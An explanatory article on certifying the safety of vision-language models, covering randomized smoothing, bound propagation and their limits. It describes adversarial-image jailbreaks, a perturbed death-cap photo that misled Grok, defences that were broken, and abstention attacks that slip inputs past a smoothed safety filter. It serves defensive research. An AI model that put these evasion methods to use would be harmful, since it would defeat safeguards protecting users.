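# Can certified robustness guarantees cover the safety behaviour of multimodal models?

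## What would a certified safety guarantee for a multimodal model say?

In machine learning, a certificate is a proof that a property of a model holds for every input in a specified set, sometimes only with a stated statistical confidence. Researchers first sought such proofs for image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list, because tiny deliberate changes to an image can make the label wrong. Vision-language models, which take an image and text and generate text, have the same weakness. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, but an attacker can sometimes get them to comply by altering the image. A certificate that ruled this out would be useful, but it is surprisingly hard to specify what it would have to state.

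### Why a test is not a proof

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker chooses to make the model err. In the textbook example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it "gibbon" after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. An attacker with access to the network's parameters can compute how the "gibbon" score responds to each pixel, change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeat. Each change has a negligible effect on its own, but a picture has tens of thousands of pixel values, so the effects add up.

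Researchers have proposed defences for more than a decade, and other researchers have broken them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reviews this history. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten published methods for detecting adversarial images. A year later, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and broke seven, all of which had merely obscured the slope information that attack algorithms follow. A team led by Florian Tramèr then broke all thirteen defences it examined from 2018 to 2020. Defences for language models have failed in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports attacks that broke 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% against most, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero.

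All those defences had passed tests, but a test is a search for a bad input, and a weak search can miss one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, observe that testing a classifier can show only that a specific attack found nothing. A certificate covers every picture within a stated distance of the original. If none of them changes the label, no attack, including one not yet invented, can find a picture within that distance that does.

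*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attacks and proofs as bounding the same quantity from opposite sides. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 300 of 1,000 pictures, and a certification method proves that 450 of the others are robust. The true number of robust pictures is then between 450 and 700, because the remaining 250 have been neither fooled by the attack nor proven robust.

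### Soundness, threat models and distances

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input that has a counterexample in the specified set. If a photograph of a stop sign has a billion permitted alterations, and exactly one makes the classifier output "speed limit", a sound method must withhold its certificate. A sound method that sometimes withholds a certificate even when no such alteration exists is incomplete. Methods that scale to large networks are usually incomplete because deciding the question exactly is NP-complete, so in practice the computation can grow explosively with the size of the network. Some methods relax soundness slightly and allow a false certificate with a small fixed probability, such as 0.1%.

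The threat model is the set of changes that an attacker is assumed able to make. For example, the attacker may be able to change any pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, but not the text. A certificate built on this threat model does not cover a sticker pasted over a corner of the picture. The guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker knows, because the proof covers every permitted input.

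Most threat models limit distance, commonly measured in one of three ways. If an attacker changes a three-pixel picture from brightness 100, 100 and 100 to 103, 104 and 100, the l2 distance, or total size of the change, is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel, here 4. The l0 distance is the number of pixels changed, here 2. For text, l0 counts changed tokens, the words and word fragments a language model reads, so swapping one token in a prompt is a distance of 1 however much it alters the meaning. For real photographs, brightness is usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, Cohen and colleagues note, an l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

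The certified radius is the largest distance from an input within which the certificate holds. With a certified radius of 0.5 around a photograph, every picture closer than 0.5 gets the same label, while a picture at 0.6 may or may not. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, write the ideal value for a model f, an input x and a distance D as

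$$r(x)=\sup\{\delta\ge 0 : f(x')=f(x)\ \text{for all}\ x'\ \text{with}\ D(x,x')\le\delta\},$$

that is, the greatest distance at which the decision still cannot change. An incomplete method usually reports a smaller figure. Note that the formula compares f(x′) with f(x) and with nothing else. If the classifier mislabels the original photograph, a perfectly valid certificate can guarantee that it will go on mislabelling all the neighbours.

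### From an image to an answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the subject, defines a vision-language model as a function that takes visual and textual input and produces an output, often text. A network called an image encoder first turns the image into a list of vectors, each summarising part of the image. A connector, usually a small network, then converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for its tokens. In Qwen3-VL, a family of models from late 2025, the connector has two layers and merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The default encoder has about 400 million parameters and the flagship model has 235 billion, so the encoder accounts for less than one five-hundredth of the total.

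The language model next processes visual tokens and text tokens as one sequence. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) writes this sequence as Z = [Zᵛ, Zᵗ], with the image before the prompt. In an alternative design, which *Where to Connect?* (2026) traces to *Flamingo*, the language model accesses the image through extra attention layers instead of as part of the sequence. Both designs generate the answer one token at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one (commonly at random, in proportion to those probabilities), appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again. The same image and prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

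Models learn refusal, which means declining requests they should not fulfil, through training. Developers show the model examples of requests with suitable replies, then reward the kinds of reply that people prefer. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters the model uses for other tasks, and no separate rule enforces it. Many products therefore add safety filters around the model. A safety filter is a classifier that labels an input safe or unsafe before the model generates an answer. Another classifier may check the answer before the user sees it.

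A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a harmful answer it was trained to refuse, and images can serve as jailbreaks. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) altered a picture so that three models complied with written requests they otherwise tended to refuse, including kinds of request that weren't used to make the picture. They tried 40 harmful instructions in four categories on one of these models, *MiniGPT-4*. With an ordinary picture attached, it gave harmful output 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the category. With an altered picture in which no pixel value changed by more than 16 levels, the range was 50% to 80%. Because the model often gave harmful output even with an ordinary picture, a proof that its behaviour could not change would have guaranteed very little about its safety.

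Those models are long obsolete, but the phenomenon persists. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, tabulate 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 21 concern safety training and 58 involve images or video. Many of the newer jailbreaks spread the harmful intent across picture and text, so that each looks innocent alone. Zhang and colleagues report that altered images that jailbreak one model often fail on another, which makes attacks harder without access to the target's parameters. But they also report that images altered to make a model see the wrong thing transfer reliably between models. They fooled production models of spring 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI this way, using an attack technique about ten years old.

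### The statement, and four choices inside it

Someone worried about such attacks would like a proof of the following, where x is an image, t a text, F the system and S a set of image-text pairs:

$$\text{for every } (x,t)\in S:\quad \text{the response } F(x,t)\ \text{is harmless.}$$

The word "every" separates this statement from a benchmark score. Everything else in it has to be chosen: the set S, the object F to certify, the confidence with which the statement holds, and the property that "harmless" stands for. Because these choices can differ, two certificates can both match the formula and have almost nothing in common.

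The easiest set S to handle is a small ball, which consists of one fixed prompt paired with every picture within some l2 distance of one photograph. A different prompt needs a new certificate. Someone worried about attacks wants S to be closer to everything an attacker might send. Qi and colleagues doubt that small balls come anywhere near that, since a jailbreaker doesn't need to keep the changes to a picture invisible. A certificate for a small ball also assumes that the right decision is the same for every input in the ball. This is reasonable for faint pixel changes, because a slightly noisy picture of a panda still shows a panda. In text, changing one word can turn "how do I treat a burn" into "how do I cause a burn", and a model certified to make the same decision on both prompts would be wrong on one of them.

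The choice of F, the object being certified, matters just as much. Delattre and colleagues certify a safety filter, proving that an input it flags as unsafe stays flagged under permitted changes to the image and text. This doesn't cover what the model does with inputs the filter lets through. One could instead certify the image encoder by proving that small pixel changes move its output vectors only a limited distance, but that alone implies nothing about the text the model generates. A third option is to certify a smoothed system, a new model defined by a vote over the original model's outputs on noisy copies of the input. The guarantee then covers the smoothed system rather than the original model. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that the content-moderation version of their smoothed system outputs the label "harmful" or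 "harmless", whereas the original model would write a reply. Most people care about the deployed model, including its random sampling and any filters around it, but Jain and colleagues place end-to-end certification of generation and safety behaviour largely outside the reach of current guarantees.

Confidence enters twice, and it is easy to run the two together. Since a language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, any text at all has some chance of appearing unless the system cuts off the unlikely tokens. Read strictly, then, "the response is harmless" is false for nearly every model that samples its answers. A statement with a hope of being true has a probability inside it:

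$$\text{for every } (x,t)\in S:\quad \Pr[F(x,t)\ \text{is harmless}]\ \ge\ 1-\eta.$$

If η is 0.001, the model could give a thousand harmful answers per million requests on average, and the certificate would still be true. The proof may also rely on random samples, in which case the guarantee holds only with some confidence, say 99.9%. That figure measures how reliable the certification procedure is, not how likely a given answer is to be safe.

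### Labels are easy, harm is not

The remaining choice is the property to certify, which is much easier to specify for a classifier. A classifier gives each label a score and returns the label with the highest. To certify "cat", one finds the minimum of the cat score minus the dog score over all permitted pictures, and does the same for every other label. If all these minima are above zero, the classifier returns "cat" for every permitted picture. Li and colleagues state the whole verification problem in this form. Nobody has to define what a cat is, because the proof only compares scores.

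Generated answers have no such short list. Seferis and colleagues consider treating every distinct answer as its own class but dismiss the idea because the number of classes would be the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum length. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and answers of just 32 tokens would give 10¹²⁸ classes. "I can't help with that" and "I cannot help with that" would also count as different decisions, so a harmless change of wording would make the certificate fail.

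Grouping answers into harmful and harmless reduces the number of classes to two, but something has to do the grouping, and harm depends on context. A request for a joke about how the creatures in a picture smell is silly if the picture shows skunks but abusive if it shows refugees, although neither the request nor either photograph is objectionable alone. Delattre and colleagues build their evaluation around such cases, where the filter has to judge image and text together, and they show that separate certificates for each do not in general combine into a certificate for both. Even with the full context, there is no formal definition of harm to use in a proof. In practice, the proof relies instead on a judge, a model that labels generated responses harmful or harmless. The guarantee therefore applies to the judge's labels, and the proof can be valid even if the judge labels a dangerous answer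 harmless.

Refusal is much easier to recognise than harm, so the guarantee could be that if the model refuses a harmful request, it will still refuse however an attacker adjusts the image within the permitted set. Such a guarantee would be useful, but a refusal can be harmful, and a reply that doesn't refuse can be harmless. For example, a model asked for a speech against an ethnic group might decline, then explain its decision by repeating the slanders as if they were fact. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive replies, summarises recent work that found refusal-based safety to be shallow, because it depends more on the surface form of declining than on what the output contains.

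A model can also avoid harm without refusing. For example, when a user asks how to get into a locked car, it can explain how to prove ownership to a locksmith and leave out break-in techniques. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards helpfulness within safety limits and penalises unsafe output according to its severity. In the paper's comparisons, models trained this way were more helpful, and they were safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses. The better this training works, the less of a model's safe behaviour a certificate about refusal covers, because the model more often behaves safely without refusing.

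A model can also give a harmful answer to a request it should not refuse. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of a death cap, a deadly mushroom, so that the chatbot *Grok* identified it as an edible oyster mushroom and called it safe to eat. Even a correct certificate that *Grok* would always refuse dangerous requests would not have applied, because the question was reasonable.

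## How does randomized smoothing turn noisy votes into a guarantee?

Randomized smoothing leaves the original classifier alone and builds a second one from it. The original is the base model, f. The second is the smoothed model, g, which gives a picture x whichever label f would give most often to copies of x with random noise added:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

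Here c ranges over the possible labels and ε is Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. When brightness runs from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.5 makes the picture very grainy.

The intuition, from Seferis and colleagues, is that a small change to a picture can alter f's output in any way but barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies around the picture. The old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much. The rest of the method works out how much it can change.

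### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute the exact share of noisy copies that a neural network assigns to each label, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues start with 100 noisy copies of the picture and take the most common label as the candidate. They then draw 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label. They use fresh copies because the candidate's share of the first batch is probably slightly higher than its true share.

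The count gives an estimate of p_A, the true share of noisy copies that get the candidate label. If the estimate is too high, a radius based on it will be too large. The method therefore uses the lower limit of a Clopper-Pearson interval, a 1934 technique for bounding a proportion from a count. This limit is the value of p_A at which a count at least this high would occur with only a small probability α. If α is 0.001, the limit exceeds the true p_A in at most one run in 1,000 on average, so up to 50 of 50,000 certificates may be false.

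If the lower limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it reports the candidate label with the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

using the lower limit in place of p_A. The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ at 0.5, a lower limit of 0.9 certifies an l2 radius of 0.64, and a lower limit of 0.99 certifies 1.16.

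### Why the worst case is a half-space

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose an attacker changes the picture from x to x + δ. We know only that f gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. Many classifiers fit that description, so we take the one that gives label A to the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ. If even this classifier gives label A to more than half of them, so does f.

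Any picture z could arise as a noisy copy of x or as a noisy copy of x + δ, with different probabilities. For Gaussian noise the ratio of the two is

$$\frac{p(z\mid x+\delta)}{p(z\mid x)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each picture that a classifier labels A adds to A's share both before and after the move. The worst classifier must reach p_A before the move while adding as little as possible after it, so it labels the pictures with the lowest after-to-before ratios A until their share before the move reaches p_A. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two statistical hypotheses apart, proves that no other classifier with the same p_A gives A a smaller share after the move. If a classifier skipped some low-ratio pictures and included high-ratio ones, swapping amounts of the two that were equal before the move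 would keep p_A the same and lower A's share after it.

The formula depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the attacker's direction. So the pictures with the lowest ratios are all those on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, a region called a half-space. The worst classifier gives label A to everything in this half-space and another label to everything outside it.

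Only one dimension now matters. Along the attacker's direction, the noisy copies of x form a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a share p_A of them to fall on the near side, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attacker moves the centre of the bell curve towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, the l2 size of the change, which leaves label A with a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

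In the worst case, label A's share of the votes stays above one half until the centre of the noise reaches the boundary, so the certified radius is the distance from x to the boundary. With σ at 0.5 and p_A at 0.9, that distance is 0.64. An attack of size 0.5 can cut label A's share from 90% to 61% at worst, so A still wins.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from p_A alone. For any change larger than R, the half-space classifier has the same p_A, but the label flips. Real networks aren't half-spaces, so a smoothed model is often robust somewhat beyond its certified radius, but proving this would take more information about f than its votes.

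A system need not decide by majority. A smoothed safety filter can flag an input as unsafe whenever the smoothed probability of "unsafe" is above a detection threshold τ. The same argument then asks when the worst-case share falls to τ instead of one half, and the answer, in the form Delattre and colleagues use, is

$$R=\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right).$$

Setting τ to 0.5 recovers the earlier formula, because Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero. Delattre and colleagues choose a τ far below one half for "unsafe" decisions. With σ at 0.5 and p_A at 0.9, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the certified radius from 0.64 to 1.28. Even an input that f labels unsafe on only 30% of its noisy copies gets a radius of 0.38. The drawback is false alarms, since the filter also flags any harmless input that f labels unsafe on more than a tenth of its copies. The threshold condition also applies to text.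 There the noise masks or replaces tokens, as in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), and a different calculation takes the place of the bell curve.

### The number of samples caps the radius

Imagine a base model that gives the same label to every picture in existence. Its smoothed version is robust at any distance, yet no finite sample can prove it. If all n noisy copies get the same label, the Clopper-Pearson limit is the value of p for which pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n). The largest radius that n samples can ever certify is therefore

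$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, a unanimous vote gives these figures:

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each row takes ten times as much computation as the one above it and adds less to the radius. If 100 of 10,000 copies get some other label, the radius drops from 1.60 to about 1.11.

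Using fewer samples reduces the radius less when the vote is far from unanimous. Suppose f gives the leading label to 80% of the noisy copies. The radius is about 0.41 with 100,000 samples and still about 0.35 with 1,000. Seferis and colleagues build on this kind of effect to derive rules for how radius and accuracy depend on the number of samples. They conclude that one can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples with little loss overall. That is encouraging for large models, but the number of samples still limits how large a radius can be certified.

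Two papers from 2026 try to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, because certifying the usual 50,000 test pictures by sampling takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. It then turns the predictions into radii using conformal calibration, a statistical correction based on held-out examples. Such corrections normally guarantee a success rate across inputs that resemble the held-out ones, which is weaker than a guarantee for a particular picture that an attacker chose.

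In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy runs with a calculation that treats most of the network as linear near the picture. They then sample from the resulting approximate distribution and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to those samples. They argue that the certificate remains valid, but the bound covers only the error from sampling the approximation. If the approximation overstates p_A, the radius is too large. This is a real concern because the linear formula is meant for small noise, and Gaussian noise on a full-size photograph is large, with a typical l2 size of about 190 at σ = 0.5.

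### Results on ImageNet

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test photographs that the smoothed model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. At the time, no other certification method had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

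Adding Gaussian noise to a picture with tens of thousands of pixel values makes it look unlike any natural photograph, and a network not trained on such pictures labels them badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base model on noisy pictures. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison and found that certified accuracy falls sharply without this training.

Denoised smoothing avoids the retraining by removing noise from each copy before it reaches the classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as a base model. Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 and certified 33% at radius 0.5 with a denoiser they had trained for the purpose. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. It combined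 a public diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a public classifier of 305 million, retrained neither, and certified 71.1%, compared with 57% for the best earlier method.

The denoiser ran only once on each noisy copy. Diffusion models generate pictures in many small steps, and repeating these steps gave sharper results, but the sharp details were often absent from the original image and misled the classifier.

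This pipeline was still the standard for comparison in 2025, when *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reused its diffusion model and classifier. Later that year, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reported a new best certified accuracy on ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reported gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Lin and colleagues also report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, subject to the doubt about their approximation. The method is still improving, but none of these advances is comparable to the jump of 2022, and researchers still report results at the same radii as in 2019.

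### Large models are easy, heavy noise is not

The proof assumes nothing about f, including its layers, parameters or size. f may even give random answers, as a language model does when it samples tokens. Certifying a model only requires running it on noisy inputs and counting its answers. A model with 235 billion parameters needs more compute for each run, but the mathematics is the same, which is why smoothing is the natural candidate for vision-language models.

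Even a large model loses accuracy as noise grows. A larger σ increases the certified radius for the same vote but destroys information in the picture. The results of Carlini and colleagues show both effects. The second column below gives the ceiling for the 10,000 samples they used, calculated at α = 0.001, and the other columns give certified accuracy in percent at each radius.

| σ | Largest certifiable radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
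|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 3.20 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Certified accuracy drops to zero exactly at the limit that the number of samples places on the radius. Certifying anything at radius 2.0 requires the heaviest noise, which lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs from 82.8% to 60.0%. At radius 3.0, the pipeline does worse than earlier methods that trained their models to handle noise, the best of which reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the denoiser "hallucinates" and draws features of the wrong object.

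Hedayatnia and colleagues put this into a formula. The denoiser works by estimating the noise and subtracting it, so if the true noise is σε and the estimate is σε̂, the cleaned picture is

$$\hat x = x+\sigma\,(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon).$$

Any mistake in the estimate is multiplied by σ. On 3,000 small test pictures, the cleaned versions drifted further from the originals as σ rose. The proposed remedy is to search for noise that, after denoising, most confuses the classifier, and to train the classifier on the results. This works, but it means an existing classifier can no longer be used unchanged.

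Sun and colleagues observe that the best σ differs from picture to picture. But the proof compares two clouds of the same width, and if σ is chosen separately for each picture, the attacker's altered picture might get a different one. They prove that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball, and they guarantee this with a second smoothed model that outputs the noise level as its label. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and the two error probabilities add up. This eases the trade-off considerably, but a picture that becomes unrecognisable with only a little noise will still get a small radius.

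### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness within an l2 distance. Many attacks limit the l-infinity distance and change every pixel by a small amount. If a picture has d pixel values and each changes by ε, the l2 distance is ε√d. An l2 radius of R therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d.

For a standard ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. Dividing the worked example's ceiling of 1.60 by √d gives 0.0041, or about one of the 255 brightness levels. Covering the commonly studied attacks of 8 levels would take an l2 radius of about 12.2. With 10,000 unanimous votes, that radius requires a σ of 3.8, almost four times the distance from black to white.

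Gaussian noise suits l2 distance especially well, but three papers from early 2020 nearly rule out a different kind of noise that would suit l-infinity.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently for each pixel value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. The proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all pixel values. Independent noise mostly cancels in a sum, so the total varies by only about σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every pixel value moves the total by εd, which exceeds the noise once ε reaches roughly σ/√d, whatever the shape of the noise. With two labels and p_A = 0.99, the paper's exact bound is about 7.1σ/√d, while Gaussian noise achieves 2.3σ/√d. The best noise of this kind could therefore improve on Gaussian noise by a factor of at most about three,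 which at σ = 0.5 means 2.3 brightness levels instead of 0.8.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, don't assume that the noise is independent across pixels. They require the guarantee to hold for every possible base model, at every picture where the leading label is ahead by some fixed margin. The variance of the noise on 99% of the pixel values must then grow in proportion to d, the number of pixel values. Since brightness has a fixed range, the noise eventually obscures the picture. They conclude that certifying an l2 radius and dividing it by √d to get an l∞ radius is close to the best that smoothing can do.

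Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, go further and let the noise depend on the picture in any way. They add only a mild condition to keep smoothing useful, which is that for any two pictures that are far apart, some base model must still be able to tell them apart after smoothing. The l-infinity radius then cannot exceed a constant times 1/√d. They consider only two labels, but point out that existing certificates for many labels compare only the leading ones, so the limit applies to those certificates too.

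These theorems limit what can be proved from vote shares alone, without assumptions about the classifier f. They do not show that attacks exist just outside the certified radius. A method that used more information about f could prove stronger guarantees. Yang and colleagues mention one that collects many additional statistics about the base model, but it takes about 100 times as much computation.

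The l-infinity radius need not vanish as resolution rises, because larger pictures tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues observe. If one enlarges a picture from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels, each old pixel becomes a block of 16, and averaging over the block cuts the noise to a quarter. One can then use four times the σ, which cancels the fourfold rise in √d. So the radius can stay the same when the extra pixels only repeat the old ones, but for pictures of ordinary size it is very small to begin with.

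### The certificate belongs to the smoothed model

Certifying the smoothed model g does not make the base model f any more robust. A developer who certifies g but deploys f, because one run takes less compute than thousands, has no guarantee. An attacker may still be able to fool f with a change far inside the certified radius. The two models can also disagree on ordinary pictures. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is right 88.6% of the time by itself, while its smoothed version is right 82.8% of the time at the lowest noise level.

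The deployed system therefore has to add noise and count votes for every input it receives. The certificate still holds if the attacker altered the picture before the system received it, as is usually the case. If the altered picture has a certified radius of 0.7 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the original picture lies within that radius and gets the same label.

A running system also cannot take infinitely many votes, so it only approximates g. Cohen and colleagues' system abstains when the leading label isn't clearly ahead. With σ at 0.25 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this without leaving the certified ball, by pushing the vote so close to an even split that the system repeatedly abstains. If a safety filter lets an input through when it abstains, the attacker gets it past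 the filter without changing the certified label.

Certifying a clearer majority guards against this. Setting τ to 0.6 in the general formula ensures that the leading label keeps more than 60% of the vote everywhere in the ball, so a moderate number of votes is enough to identify it. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, this reduces the radius from 1.16 to 1.04.

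## How large a model can interval and linear bound methods handle?

Randomized smoothing scales to large models because it uses only the network's outputs. Bound propagation uses the network's weights to compute, layer by layer, limits on what the network can output over a whole set of inputs. If the limits rule out every wrong label, they prove that the original model is robust on that set, without adding noise or relying on random samples. But the limits loosen through the layers, and in a deep network they are often too loose to prove anything.

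### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each pixel, say brightness 0.48 to 0.52, and works out a range for every number the network computes from the pixels. Most of these numbers come from linear layers, y = Wx + b, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write this by splitting W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻:

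$$l_y = W^+ l_x + W^- u_x + b,\qquad u_y = W^+ u_x + W^- l_x + b,$$

where l and u are the lower and upper limits. For example, if two inputs each lie between 0 and 1, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 lies between −2 and 3.

Between the linear layers sit simple nonlinear functions, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never decreases, so it can be applied directly to both limits:

$$[l,u]\ \mapsto\ [\max(l,0),\ \max(u,0)].$$

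The range from −2 to 3 becomes 0 to 3. After the last layer, each label's score has a range. If the lower limit for "cat" is above the upper limit for every other label, the network labels every permitted picture "cat".

Interval bounds can be too loose because they ignore dependencies between values. In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results. Since x₂ cancels, the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore [−4, 4] for their sum. The sum could reach 4 only if x₂ were 1 in y₁ and −1 in y₂.

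The next layer starts from a range that is already too wide. If a network applies the layer from the example ten times in a row, the true range of each output is −32 to 32, but intervals give −1,024 to 1,024. After twenty layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. In general, their width grows roughly like ρᵏ, where k is the number of layers and ρ is the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) of the weight matrix with its minus signs removed, so that nothing can cancel.

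### Lines instead of intervals

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each output with a linear function of the original inputs. In the example it keeps the sum as 2x₁, so the cancellation survives and the answer is exact. ReLU is the obstacle, because its graph has a bend at zero. If a ReLU's input is certain to be positive, or certain to be negative, there is no bend to worry about. If the input x can lie on either side of zero, between l and u, CROWN encloses ReLU between two straight lines:

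$$\alpha x\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(x-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

Suppose the network in the example outputs ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). The true maximum is 2, but intervals give a limit of 4. CROWN has l = −2 and u = 2 for each ReLU, so each upper line is y/2 + 1. The two lines add up to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, so CROWN gives a limit of 3.

The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest final limits. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain that the best slopes for the output's lower limit can differ from those for its upper limit, so their tool optimises them separately. Every slope in the range gives a valid limit, so a poor search cannot make the certificate false.

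Zonotopes also preserve cancellation. A zonotope represents each number as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If the unknowns a and b are the two inputs, then y₁ is a + b, y₂ is a − b, and their sum is 2a. Each nonlinear function adds new unknowns to cover the error of approximating it, so the description can become very long in a deep network.

Branch and bound can remove the remaining looseness by dividing the problem into cases. Suppose we want to prove that the output in the example stays below 2.5. CROWN's limit of 3 is too high, so we consider the two signs of y₁ separately. If y₁ is negative, its ReLU outputs zero and the limit falls to 2, which is low enough. If y₁ is positive, the limit is still 3, so we also split on the sign of y₂. The output is linear in both of the resulting cases and never exceeds 2, so the proof needs three cases in total.

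With enough time, branch and bound either proves the property or finds a counterexample. However, 50 ReLUs with uncertain signs can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, over a quadrillion, so the method needs limits tight enough to dismiss most cases early. Tightening the limits also takes computation. According to slides for *Clip and Verify*, from the developers of the verification tool α,β-CROWN, refining the limits of every neuron in a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters would mean solving 152,000 optimisation problems.

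### Training a network to be easy to bound

In 2018 Sven Gowal and colleagues dealt with loose intervals by changing how they trained the network. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the correct label a high score on each picture. Their method also computes intervals around the picture and penalises the network if another label could score highest within them. The network's weights gradually change so that the intervals stay narrow. The trained network can then be verified with a crude method that would fail on an ordinary network of the same size.

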